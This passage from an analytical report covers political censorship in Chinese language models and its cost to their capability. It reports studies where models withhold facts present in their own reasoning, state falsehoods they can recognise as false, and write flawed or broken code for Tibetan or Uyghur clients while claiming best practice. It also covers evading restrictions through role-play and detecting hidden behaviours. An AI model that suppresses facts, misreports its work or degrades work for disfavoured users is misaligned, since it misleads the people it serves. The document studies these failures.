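Nine research assistants also compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which came from a Chinese prompt. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, but chose it only about half the time on questions unrelated to China. Because GPT-3.5 is outdated, the team repeated its comparisons in *Model Audit* with newer models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, using AI judges. Every model was more favourable to China's government when prompted in Chinese. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete state-media phrases from memory much more often than earlier ones did.

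DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a small difference between languages, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. For example, they described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the official phrase. *Cross-Model Audit* puts all the models and both languages on one scale, using the odds that judges find one answer more favourable than another. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about 40 times those of the average model. Political tuning is a more likely cause of such favourable English answers than Chinese state media, which makes up much less of the training text in English.

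The audit left out questions that a model refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent. Many of these questions concerned other countries, so the two models may avoid different subjects despite their similar refusal rates. But the rates do show that a non-Chinese model can also refuse many political questions.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers more direct evidence of tuning by comparing Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. The researchers adjusted the earlier version until its internal activity on harmless text matched that of the finished one. The match held on other subjects but not on sensitive Chinese politics. A pair of Llama models did not show this pattern. The result suggests that post-training introduced the sensitivity, although it can't show whether Alibaba intended it.

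Training data therefore seems to tilt most models towards China when people use them in Chinese. Tuning better explains why Chinese models refuse requests about China much more often than identical requests about other places, and why some of them repeat the official line even in English.

### Facts missing from the answers

Political tuning could work by making a model lose facts, or by stopping it from stating facts it still has. The difference matters for capability, because a model can't use lost facts in any task.

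In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for withheld facts in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took 646 topics from an archive of censored Chinese articles, asked the model in Chinese to comment on each, and compared its reasoning with its answer. The model gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9 per cent). On another 72 (11.1 per cent), the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with 20 control topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The model dropped the keywords most often on legal institutions, politics and history, and never on technology or the environment.

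This test is crude because an answer can discuss a topic without using the keywords, or repeat them and still leave out what happened. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's online service, so they couldn't tell whether the model or other software had altered the answers. The model's reasoning may also leave things out. On history, its answers often left out the topic but still closely matched its reasoning, so Qiu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning had sometimes already strayed from the question.

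*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence that politically tuned models retain facts they often misstate. The researchers tested open-weight Qwen3 models, which run without their developer's service filter. The models often made false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, but sometimes answered correctly. When asked to judge whether their own answers were false, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model.

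Casademunt and colleagues' study and tests of models with the restrictions removed both show that tuning left much of the forbidden knowledge in place. The study doesn't show how often Qwen misleads ordinary users, because the researchers chose 90 questions that had produced especially inaccurate answers. Keeping the forbidden knowledge should limit the loss of capability, because some of it may be useful elsewhere. It also makes the control less secure, since everyone who downloads the weights gets the forbidden facts too. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen.

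### From answers to actions

The models' obedience in these studies was strong but incomplete. The Chinese models' average refusal rate was below the security standard's 95 per cent in every study, though the researchers chose different questions from those companies use. Political restrictions also often fail when a user rewords a request.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing obedience in actions, because the users in their study wanted practical help. A model that won't help organise a petition in Shanghai serves the government's interests only by refusing to help, not by acting on the government's behalf.

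Ozerov tested Chinese models inside software that lets them work as coding agents. They usually refused less often, endorsed official positions less often and gave answers less favorable to China than they did as chatbots. Developers may do most of their political tuning on ordinary conversations, so it could carry over poorly to other settings. But Ozerov only asked the agents political questions and didn't observe how they behaved during a long task.

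He also gave models routine tasks that touched on politics. Some inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, although the user had not asked for a political position. OpenAI's latest image model did this too, so the habit may come from training data rather than political tuning. Political subjects can also make a model write worse code, which doesn't help the government.

None of these studies tested whether a Chinese model would protect the government without being told to, for example by reporting an activist whose files it was organising. Developers have little reason to train for this, because China's standard doesn't test it. There is good evidence that Chinese models often keep quiet or repeat the official line, especially in Chinese, but hardly any that they would be loyal agents.

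## Does political tuning lower a model's general ability?

Political tuning makes models worse at answering some political questions. Its effect on their mathematics or programming is harder to measure, because no leading developer has published two versions of a model that differ only in their political restrictions. The closest substitute is to remove the restrictions from a Chinese open-weight model and test it again. Several companies have removed such restrictions since early 2025, and those that tested general ability report almost no change.

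Yu's 2024 comparison of more and less censored chatbots suggested a tradeoff on questions close to politics, but her results were inconsistent. When she asked for an imaginary speech about China from Donald Trump's first day in office, Alibaba's Qianwen refused on the less restricted site but wrote a lively speech on the approved one. All four models criticised China's semiconductor policy and made every point that ChatGPT made. Yu didn't test the models on mathematics or programming, so her results don't show whether political tuning lowers general ability.

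### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship. The company's experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors and collected 40,000 user prompts about them, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose exactly where it got the accurate answers for retraining.

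Perplexity ran the tests itself. Human annotators and AI judges checked the model's answers to more than 1,000 sensitive examples. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the change had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". The company compared the full model with the original on four public tests. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* charts the results, and Neowin noticed only small discrepancies.

Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives exact scores for a smaller version of the model, on the same four tests and one more:

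| Test | Content | Questions | Original | Modified | Rough margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | about 14,000 | 88.52 | 88.40 | 0.7 |
| DROP | Reading passages that require counting or arithmetic | about 9,500 | 84.55 | 84.83 | 1 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 198 | 65.2 | 65.05 | 9 |
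| AIME 2024 | An American school mathematics contest | 30 | 70 | 70 | 23 |

The differences are all 0.3 points or less and go in both directions. After the same change, the model's score for evading or sanitising sensitive subjects fell from 80.53 to 0.2.

The margins in the last column show how large a difference could easily arise by chance. If two models have about the same accuracy p on n questions, and their errors are independent, the 95 per cent margin on the difference between their scores is roughly

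1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

This is nearly 4 points for 500 questions at 90 per cent accuracy, and about 20 points for 30 questions at 80 per cent. The identical AIME scores are therefore very weak evidence, because the modified model could be much worse at such problems and still match the original on one set of 30. The MMLU result is far more informative, since it makes a loss of more than about 1 point unlikely.

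Testing both models on the same questions can narrow the margin of error, because two versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If d is the number of questions that exactly one of the models answers correctly, the margin for two models with similar scores is about 1.96 × √d / n, where n is the total number of questions. On a 500-question test, d would be about 90 for two unrelated models with 90 per cent accuracy. It might be only 20 for two versions of the same model, which would cut the margin from nearly 4 points to less than 2. Calculating d requires both models' results on each question, and Perplexity published only the totals.

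Three of Perplexity's five comparisons are also less reliable, because the company took the original model's scores from DeepSeek's paper instead of measuring them itself. Small differences in how two teams run a test can change a score by more than the 0.3 points at issue. Perplexity ran both models itself on MMLU and DROP, the two largest tests.

The smaller model is based on Llama, which the American company Meta pretrained without interference from Chinese regulators. It acquired DeepSeek's political habits later, when DeepSeek trained it on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The scores in the table are therefore good evidence about restrictions added in later training, but they can't show whether censored pretraining data does damage.

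### An apparent collapse on hard problems

Standard tests may be too easy to expose a loss of ability that appears only in long chains of reasoning. Soon after R1 1776 was released, the Hugging Face user sszymczyk seemed to find such a loss, reported in *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*. The test tells a model who is descended from whom in a group of people, then asks how two of them are related. With 8 people, R1 1776 scored 98 per cent and the original DeepSeek R1 scored 96.5, but with 64 people the scores were 20.5 and 78.

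The pattern suggested that the modification had done hidden damage to the model, but the model's written reasoning also began normally and then drifted into capital letters, missing spaces and misspelled words. A Perplexity engineer ran the 64-person puzzles on another copy of the model, which scored 77.5 per cent, and confirmed that the company's online service was at fault. After Perplexity fixed the service, sszymczyk repeated the test and R1 1776 came first in the ranking. On harder puzzles with 128 people, the two models performed almost equally.

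This is the most convincing evidence that R1 1776 lost nothing important, because an outsider who first believed the opposite ran a demanding test. But the test covers only one kind of puzzle. The false alarm also shows why anyone who tests a model through an online service should check for problems with the service before attributing poor results to the model's weights.

### Other modified models

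Other companies report similar results with less detail. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Microsoft retrained on about 350,000 examples covering subjects on which the original was reported to be biased. In Microsoft's own tests, the retrained model kept the original's ability in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. However, Microsoft also trained it on 110,000 general safety examples. If removing political restrictions raised the model's ability and safety training lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

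In December 2025 Multiverse Computing released a modified Qwen model that, according to its *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025), behaved identically to the original on prompts that did not trigger censorship. The security company Hirundo found that its modified version of Qwen3-Coder wrote working programs about as often as the original on ten programming tasks.

Modifying a model can remove most of its censorship, according to Interpretic AI's test of Qwen3.8-27B in October 2026. The company put Pan and Xu's political questions, in Chinese, to the original model and to its own modified version. Another AI model judged that the original censored its answers to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions, and the modified version to 4. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that Interpretic did not name the judge or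 say whether anyone had checked its verdicts by hand, and reports finding no independent replication by 1 November. Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer may still be wrong. The test measured only censorship, so it can't show whether the modified model gained or lost ability in other subjects.

In November the American company Nous Research published a more informative test of the same Qwen model, which it had retrained to favour Western values. The company's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) compares the original and retrained models on 803 English questions about subjects such as free expression, surveillance and the environment, each with two to four facts that a good answer should contain. An AI judge, Grok 4.7, scored the answers without knowing which model wrote them. With step-by-step reasoning switched off in both models, the share of answers that adopted the Chinese state's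 account fell from 22 to 0.9 per cent after retraining, and the average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5.

So the loss of capability on these subjects seems substantial, but part of the gain probably comes from the retraining itself. Nous Research used a better-informed model, Inkling, as a teacher, so the retrained model could have learned new facts rather than just started stating those it already had. Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B hardly ever adopted the official account, yet it scored only 2.58. The two measures also overlap, since an answer that contradicts even one required fact scores zero. And the retrained model isn't strictly unrestricted, because Nous Research deliberately gave it different political values.

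### What removing a restriction cannot show

Even a perfect before-and-after test would not measure the whole capability cost. Let A₀ be the score that a model would have had if its developer had never restricted it, A₁ its score with the restrictions, and A₂ its score after another company has removed them. Then

C = A₀ − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₀ − A₂)

The companies' tests measure only A₂ − A₁. Suppose an unrestricted model would have scored 82 and political tuning lowered its score to 80. If removing the restrictions does not restore the lost 2 points, the modified model also scores 80, and the test shows no difference even though tuning lowered the score. The result would be the same if removing the restrictions restored those 2 points but also caused a new 2-point loss.

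Tuning can do lasting damage because it changes the weights that a model uses for everything else. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against assuming that such training has no side effects or can be reversed, and recommends testing for lost abilities whenever a developer adds or removes it.

The modified models may also keep some of their political training. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that removing a model's refusals did not remove its bias about Taiwan. A company that compares a heavily restricted model with a slightly restricted one will miss any loss of ability caused by the political training both still have.

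Still, the near-equal scores rule out the possibility that political restrictions were suppressing a large amount of mathematical or reasoning ability that the model still had. If they were, removing them in R1 1776 should have raised its scores. Any large loss of ability would have to be one that retraining can't undo, and the best way to look for it is to add restrictions to a model and measure how its ability changes.

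### Adding restrictions

In 2025, Huawei and researchers at Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek-R1 to produce DeepSeek-R1-Safe, using 1,000 of Huawei's AI chips and no help from DeepSeek, Gizmodo reports. According to The Standard, Huawei said the new model lost less than 1 per cent of the original's performance and was nearly 100 per cent successful at blocking common harmful content, including politically sensitive material.

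This is close to the experiment the formula requires, and it suggests that the loss of ability is small. But Huawei ran the tests and wanted to show that a safe model could also be capable. The original DeepSeek-R1 already had political restrictions, so the tests measured only the effect of adding more. The new restrictions were also fairly easy to evade. Their success rate fell to 40 per cent when testers disguised a request, for instance as role-play or in code. A government that insisted on obedience in those cases too might have to accept a bigger loss of ability.

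Waight and colleagues needed only a few thousand state-scripted articles to make Llama 2 more favorable to Beijing. After training on 64,000 of them, Fortune reports, the model went from calling China an autocracy to calling it democratic. The experiment measured political slant, so it doesn't show what happened to the model's other abilities. But training on so little text is less likely to damage them, especially if the developer mixes in ordinary material.

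In other kinds of post-training, the mix of training data affects how much general ability a model loses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model to please human raters lowered its scores on several public tests, including DROP. They reduced these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the later training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found almost no overall effect on a set of multiple-choice exams, where GPT-4 averaged 73.7 per cent before this kind of training and 74.0 per cent after.

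Safety training can lower a model's general ability much more when developers do it crudely. The clearest example is the DirectRefusal dataset tested in *Safety Tax*, which pairs harmful requests with a very short line of reasoning and a refusal. Training on it lowered one model's average score on three reasoning tests by about 31 points. Training on SafeChain, which includes fuller reasoning, lowered the same model's score by about 7 points. The short examples may have taught the model to reason less about everything, including mathematics, which the requests didn't involve.

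These losses are strong evidence against assuming that political tuning leaves general ability intact. A developer who trained a reasoning model on thousands of curt political refusals might do similar damage, but any routine test before release would reveal a fall of 31 points. Competition gives Chinese companies a strong reason to find a less damaging method. Losses in the safety experiments ranged from 1 to 31 points, which suggests that how a model is restricted matters more than whether it is restricted. Reframing may do less damage than refusal, since a model that explains the official position is still trained to write full answers, but nobody appears to have tested this.

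### Removing text before pretraining

Political tuning leaves much of the forbidden knowledge in the model. To remove that knowledge, a government would have to take it out of the pretraining text, which could lower the model's general ability more than tuning does. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing a large model trained without text on Chinese political subjects to an otherwise identical model. However, researchers have made this kind of comparison for dangerous scientific knowledge.

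In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that material, but about as well as the ordinary ones on general tests. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required. The ignorance was also hard to reverse, and persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject.

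Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found much the same in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their filter reduced a model's above-chance accuracy by a third on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It caused no significant loss in general knowledge, mathematics or programming.

By analogy, a developer could probably remove material about Tiananmen or Falun Gong from a model's training data without making the model noticeably worse at calculus. The censorship would also be harder to undo, since people who downloaded the model could not easily recover facts it had never learned. They could still supply the facts themselves, for example by giving the model a foreign newspaper article.

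The analogy is weaker for political knowledge as a whole, because text about dangerous biology is mostly technical and easy to recognise, while opinions about a government turn up in novels, business news, jokes and family histories. A filter that caught them all would also remove much that a model needs to understand people. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also too small to solve the hardest mathematical and programming problems, so a loss that affected only those problems would not have appeared in the results.

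More precise filters should do less damage to neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping related knowledge such as biology. They compared deleting whole documents with filtering only the relevant tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens did less harm to the abilities they wanted to keep. It was also more effective in larger models.

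### Banning some subjects or approving everything

A government can ban certain subjects, or it can demand that officials approve everything a model reads. These demands have very different effects on the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated how a model's errors in predicting text depend on its size and the amount of text it learns from. In their formula, the part of the error due to limited text is proportional to

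D^−0.28

where D is the number of tokens. If a ban removes 5 per cent of the text, this part of the error grows by a factor of 0.95^−0.28, or about 1.4 per cent. If an approval rule leaves only 0.5 per cent of the text, it grows by a factor of 0.005^−0.28, or about 4.4. The developer could easily make up for the first loss by collecting a little more text. The second would cripple a general-purpose model.

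This calculation treats all text as equally useful, which it isn't. A developer could train on a small collection several times, and removing junk can make a model better. A sensible government would also approve mathematics and computer code in bulk, since they contain almost no politics. The worst losses would then be in general knowledge and everyday language. But officials could not read the trillions of words used to train a leading model, and if they had to vouch for every page, they would approve very little.

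China's 2025 security standard is much closer to a ban on certain subjects, although developers can also lose the harmless text in a source rejected for exceeding its 5 per cent limit. The effect depends on how many large and useful sources exceed the limit, and there are no public figures on that.

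## How much of the gap between Chinese and American models could censorship explain?

Before-and-after tests miss any harm from censored pretraining text or frightened staff. The gap between the best Chinese and American models includes both kinds of harm, along with the effects of everything else that differs between the two countries. The gap can therefore give a rough upper limit on how much censorship has harmed Chinese models, as long as the other causes are taken into account.

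### The size of the gap

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. Chinese models have lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model that led the index was American.

CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Its method treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θ, each question j has a difficulty δ, and

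P(model i solves question j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. By this estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro was as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

Estimates of the gap fell sharply in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. American policymakers had taken comfort in a lag of 6 to 12 months, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). After the release, some analysts spoke of "weeks", according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, calculated K3's lag on two indexes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did a similar calculation for K3's October successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

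Two other estimates cover only cyber ability, meaning skill at breaking into computer systems. They come from *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | about 2 | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data |
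| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks | about 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests | 6–7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Time to reach earlier frontier scores | about 3 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated cyberattacks | about 4 | AISI |

Two writers who follow the industry closely weighed the evidence on K3 less formally, and their estimates fell in the middle. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, thought the lag was now three to five months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and guessed six.

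### Why the estimates disagree

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train for public tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. This probably explains most of the difference between the estimated lags of two months and eight months for the same DeepSeek model.

The choice of tests matters even when an outsider chooses them. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, gives 58 per cent of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short programming problems, which are K3's strengths. Epoch's index accounts for how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. scaling01 prefers it for that reason, and notes that on difficult mathematics K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

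Most estimates also leave out American models that the public can't use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, though its own staff had been using a version since February. A lag measured backwards from K3 ignores Mythos Preview, because K3 was far less capable. scaling01 instead estimated how long a Chinese model would take to match Mythos Preview, with central forecasts of between 8.6 and 11 months from its launch. The Chinese position in July 2026 could therefore be described as five weeks behind or eleven months behind, depending on the method.

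The gap is hard to measure in months because the frontier moves in jumps. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. But the difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart.

A lag of three to eight months fits most of this evidence. The estimates of a few weeks depend on a narrow set of tests and measure the lag just after a strong Chinese release, when it is always shortest.

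### Chips, money and people

Computing power is the most obvious alternative to censorship as an explanation for the gap. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

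American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese factories can't yet replace them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling eases the shortage, and Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. The shortage comes mostly from a foreign government's policy, so any disadvantage it causes Chinese developers is not a result of making their models politically obedient.

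Chinese companies also have less money. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Political pressure on staff in China may be one reason they stay away, so the effects of talent and politics can't be fully separated.

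### Learning from American models

Chinese developers have some advantages that narrow the gap, including distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. It guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad ability with several times less computing power, though not ten times less.

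In Interconnects, Lambert argues that distillation contributed relatively little to K3 and that Moonshot is simply very good at building models. Moonshot reported that changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. Lambert also points out that catching up is cheaper than inventing something new. Epoch's article is more sceptical about Chinese efficiency, because American laboratories also have excellent researchers and have far more computing power for experiments.

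Both accept, though, that something is making up for part of the shortage of chips.

### Where Chinese models fall behind

If censorship caused much of the gap, Chinese models should be furthest behind on Chinese politics and history, and closest in mathematics and programming.

Chinese models do badly on Chinese politics, as Pan and Xu's tests showed, but this explains almost none of the measured gap because the indexes hardly test the subject. CAISI's benchmarks cover cybersecurity, programming, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so a model could fail every question about modern Chinese history and still be only eight months behind by CAISI's method. Censorship can widen the measured gap only by damaging abilities unrelated to politics.

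CAISI's results show where the gap comes from:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming, public test | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Programming, private test | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning, not fully public | 79% | 63% | 46% |
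| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was furthest behind in fields where there is nothing to censor. The near-tie in mathematics doesn't support the censorship explanation, because competition problems have become too easy to separate leading models. The Decoder reports that on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39 per cent, while some American models scored close to 90.

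The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has a similar profile. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it does about as well as leading American models at programming and office work, but scored 25 per cent on a physics test, against 32 for Claude Opus 5.5. On a scientific computing test that Moonshot itself reported, it scored 38 per cent, against 63 for Opus 5.5 and 68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

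Refusals don't explain the weakness in cyber. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3's ability to attack a simulated company network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it completed only 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

Censorship seems a less likely cause of this profile than distillation or training for popular tests, which both improve scores on familiar tasks more than on unfamiliar ones. If censorship damaged reasoning in general, the damage should also appear in programming, but K3 took first place in a public ranking of models' web-page code.

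Factual recall is harder to judge. Opus 5.5 beat K3.1 Pro by 61 per cent to 52 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, but that test mixes knowledge with reasoning. A large gap in pure recall would not prove much about censorship either, because small models trained on a larger model's answers often recall facts poorly, according to Epoch AI. A better test would compare a Chinese model's lag on modern Chinese politics with its lag on subjects such as Tang dynasty poetry and Brazilian history, but nobody appears to have published one.

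### Uncensored developers that are further behind

Many developers that face no Chinese censorship do no better than Chinese developers. Mistral, the leading French company, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and it scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5, too close to tell which model is better. DeepSeek-R1, released in January, scored 139.3, but it reasons step by step before answering, which the other two do not. An American model had passed Medium 3's score about eight months before Medium 3 came out.

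France has much less computing power than China, so Mistral's position may only confirm that chips matter. American companies are a better comparison in that respect. Amazon is among the world's largest owners of AI chips, but Raschka found that its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier in December 2026, almost twice the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, Interconnects ranked Moonshot third in the world, above SpaceX's AI division, Meta and Google DeepMind.

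A lag of several months is therefore common among rich laboratories and doesn't need a political explanation. Censorship may still hold Chinese models back, however. China has far more AI engineers than France, and without censorship its best models might be further ahead of the French ones or closer to the American ones.

### An upper limit, with a hole in it

Let G be the measured gap in months. Let c be the months lost to censorship, r the months lost to every other disadvantage, and h the months gained from distillation, good engineering and the cheapness of catching up. Then

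G = c + r − h, so c = G − r + h

If censorship were the only difference between the two countries, r and h would be zero and censorship would account for the whole seven-month gap. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, so seven months equals about 8 points.

Censorship could have delayed Chinese models by more than the measured gap of 7 months, because distillation and engineering may have offset some of the delay. If the shortage of chips and money added 4 months to the gap and distillation and engineering removed 8, censorship would have added 11. If the shortage added 10 months and distillation and engineering removed 6, censorship would have added only 3.

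The evidence fits the second case better. Epoch AI thinks that distillation and copying can't fully make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. If that is right, r is larger than h, and censorship accounts for less than the whole measured gap. Lambert's view of Chinese efficiency leaves more room for a hidden loss. But the efficiency he sees already reflects the harm from censorship, so a large hidden loss would mean that Chinese engineers are even better than he thinks.

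Before-and-after tests suggest that political tuning explains much less of the gap, and CAISI's scale allows a rough conversion of lost accuracy into time. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about eight months behind, so the American frontier had been rising by about 58 points a month. A model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 89 per cent loses about 18 points on this scale, or ten days of progress. Huawei reported a loss of less than 1 per cent from its added restrictions. Even if the true loss were three times that, it would explain about a month of the gap.

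That leaves censored pretraining text and pressure on staff, whose effects nobody has measured in this way. If these effects were building up quickly, the gap should have widened as the rules took hold after 2023. On cyber, the gap instead narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* This is only weak evidence against a rapid build-up, because Chinese developers were improving in other ways at the same time. Censorship could account for a month or two of the gap without being detectable in the scores, but explaining the scores doesn't require a larger effect.

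## Where does political tuning do damage outside politics?

Benchmark questions rarely specify who is asking. A model that wrote good programs for most people and bad ones for Tibetans could therefore pass every standard programming test. If one request in 1,000 came from a client the model treated badly, and 8 more of every 100 programs it wrote for those clients had a security flaw, the overall share of flawed programs would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. Since late 2025, three companies have looked for this kind of damage by giving Chinese models ordinary programming tasks and changing who the program was for.

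### A client in Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports the first of these tests, on DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks on subjects such as databases and cryptography. The standing instructions told the model that it was a helpful code-generating assistant, and most versions added a client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Each model in the test received 30,250 prompts, covering every task in 121 wordings with five attempts at each. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

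When the instructions named no client, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable to attack, close to the 16 per cent for one Western open-weight model. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. The payment software DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a Tibetan financial institution didn't run, although the model described it as following PayPal's best practices. A website it built for Uyghurs had a sign-up form and an administrator's page but didn't check who was logged in, so any visitor could open that page and read the users' data. CrowdStrike says a football fan club's website had much milder flaws, but gives no figures.

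DeepSeek-R1 refused to write any code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with pieces of code, before it declined to help. When the model refuses, it is useless to that client, and anyone can detect the refusal without judging the quality of code.

The evidence on vulnerable code is weaker. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking results, because the 27 per cent figure applies to one very specific client. He assumed the figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan clients were lower. CrowdStrike lists all the phrases it used but not the result for each one.

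A rough calculation supports his concern. Each wording produced at most 250 programs. If the client made no difference and each program's flaws were independent, about one of the other 120 wordings would come out 8 points worse than the baseline by chance. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. Such a pattern is unlikely to appear by chance for just the groups that Beijing dislikes, but nobody outside CrowdStrike can check how closely the pattern fits without the full results.

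CrowdStrike also relied on an AI judge to score the code. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy on 85 programs that a CrowdStrike employee had scored by hand. If its mistakes are equally common in both directions and for every client, they shrink the measured gap, so a real difference of 10 points would appear as about 8. But code for a Uyghur website may contain the word "Uyghur", and if that word affected the judge's scores, it could create a gap where none existed. A sample of 85 programs is too small to rule this out.

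### A client in Washington

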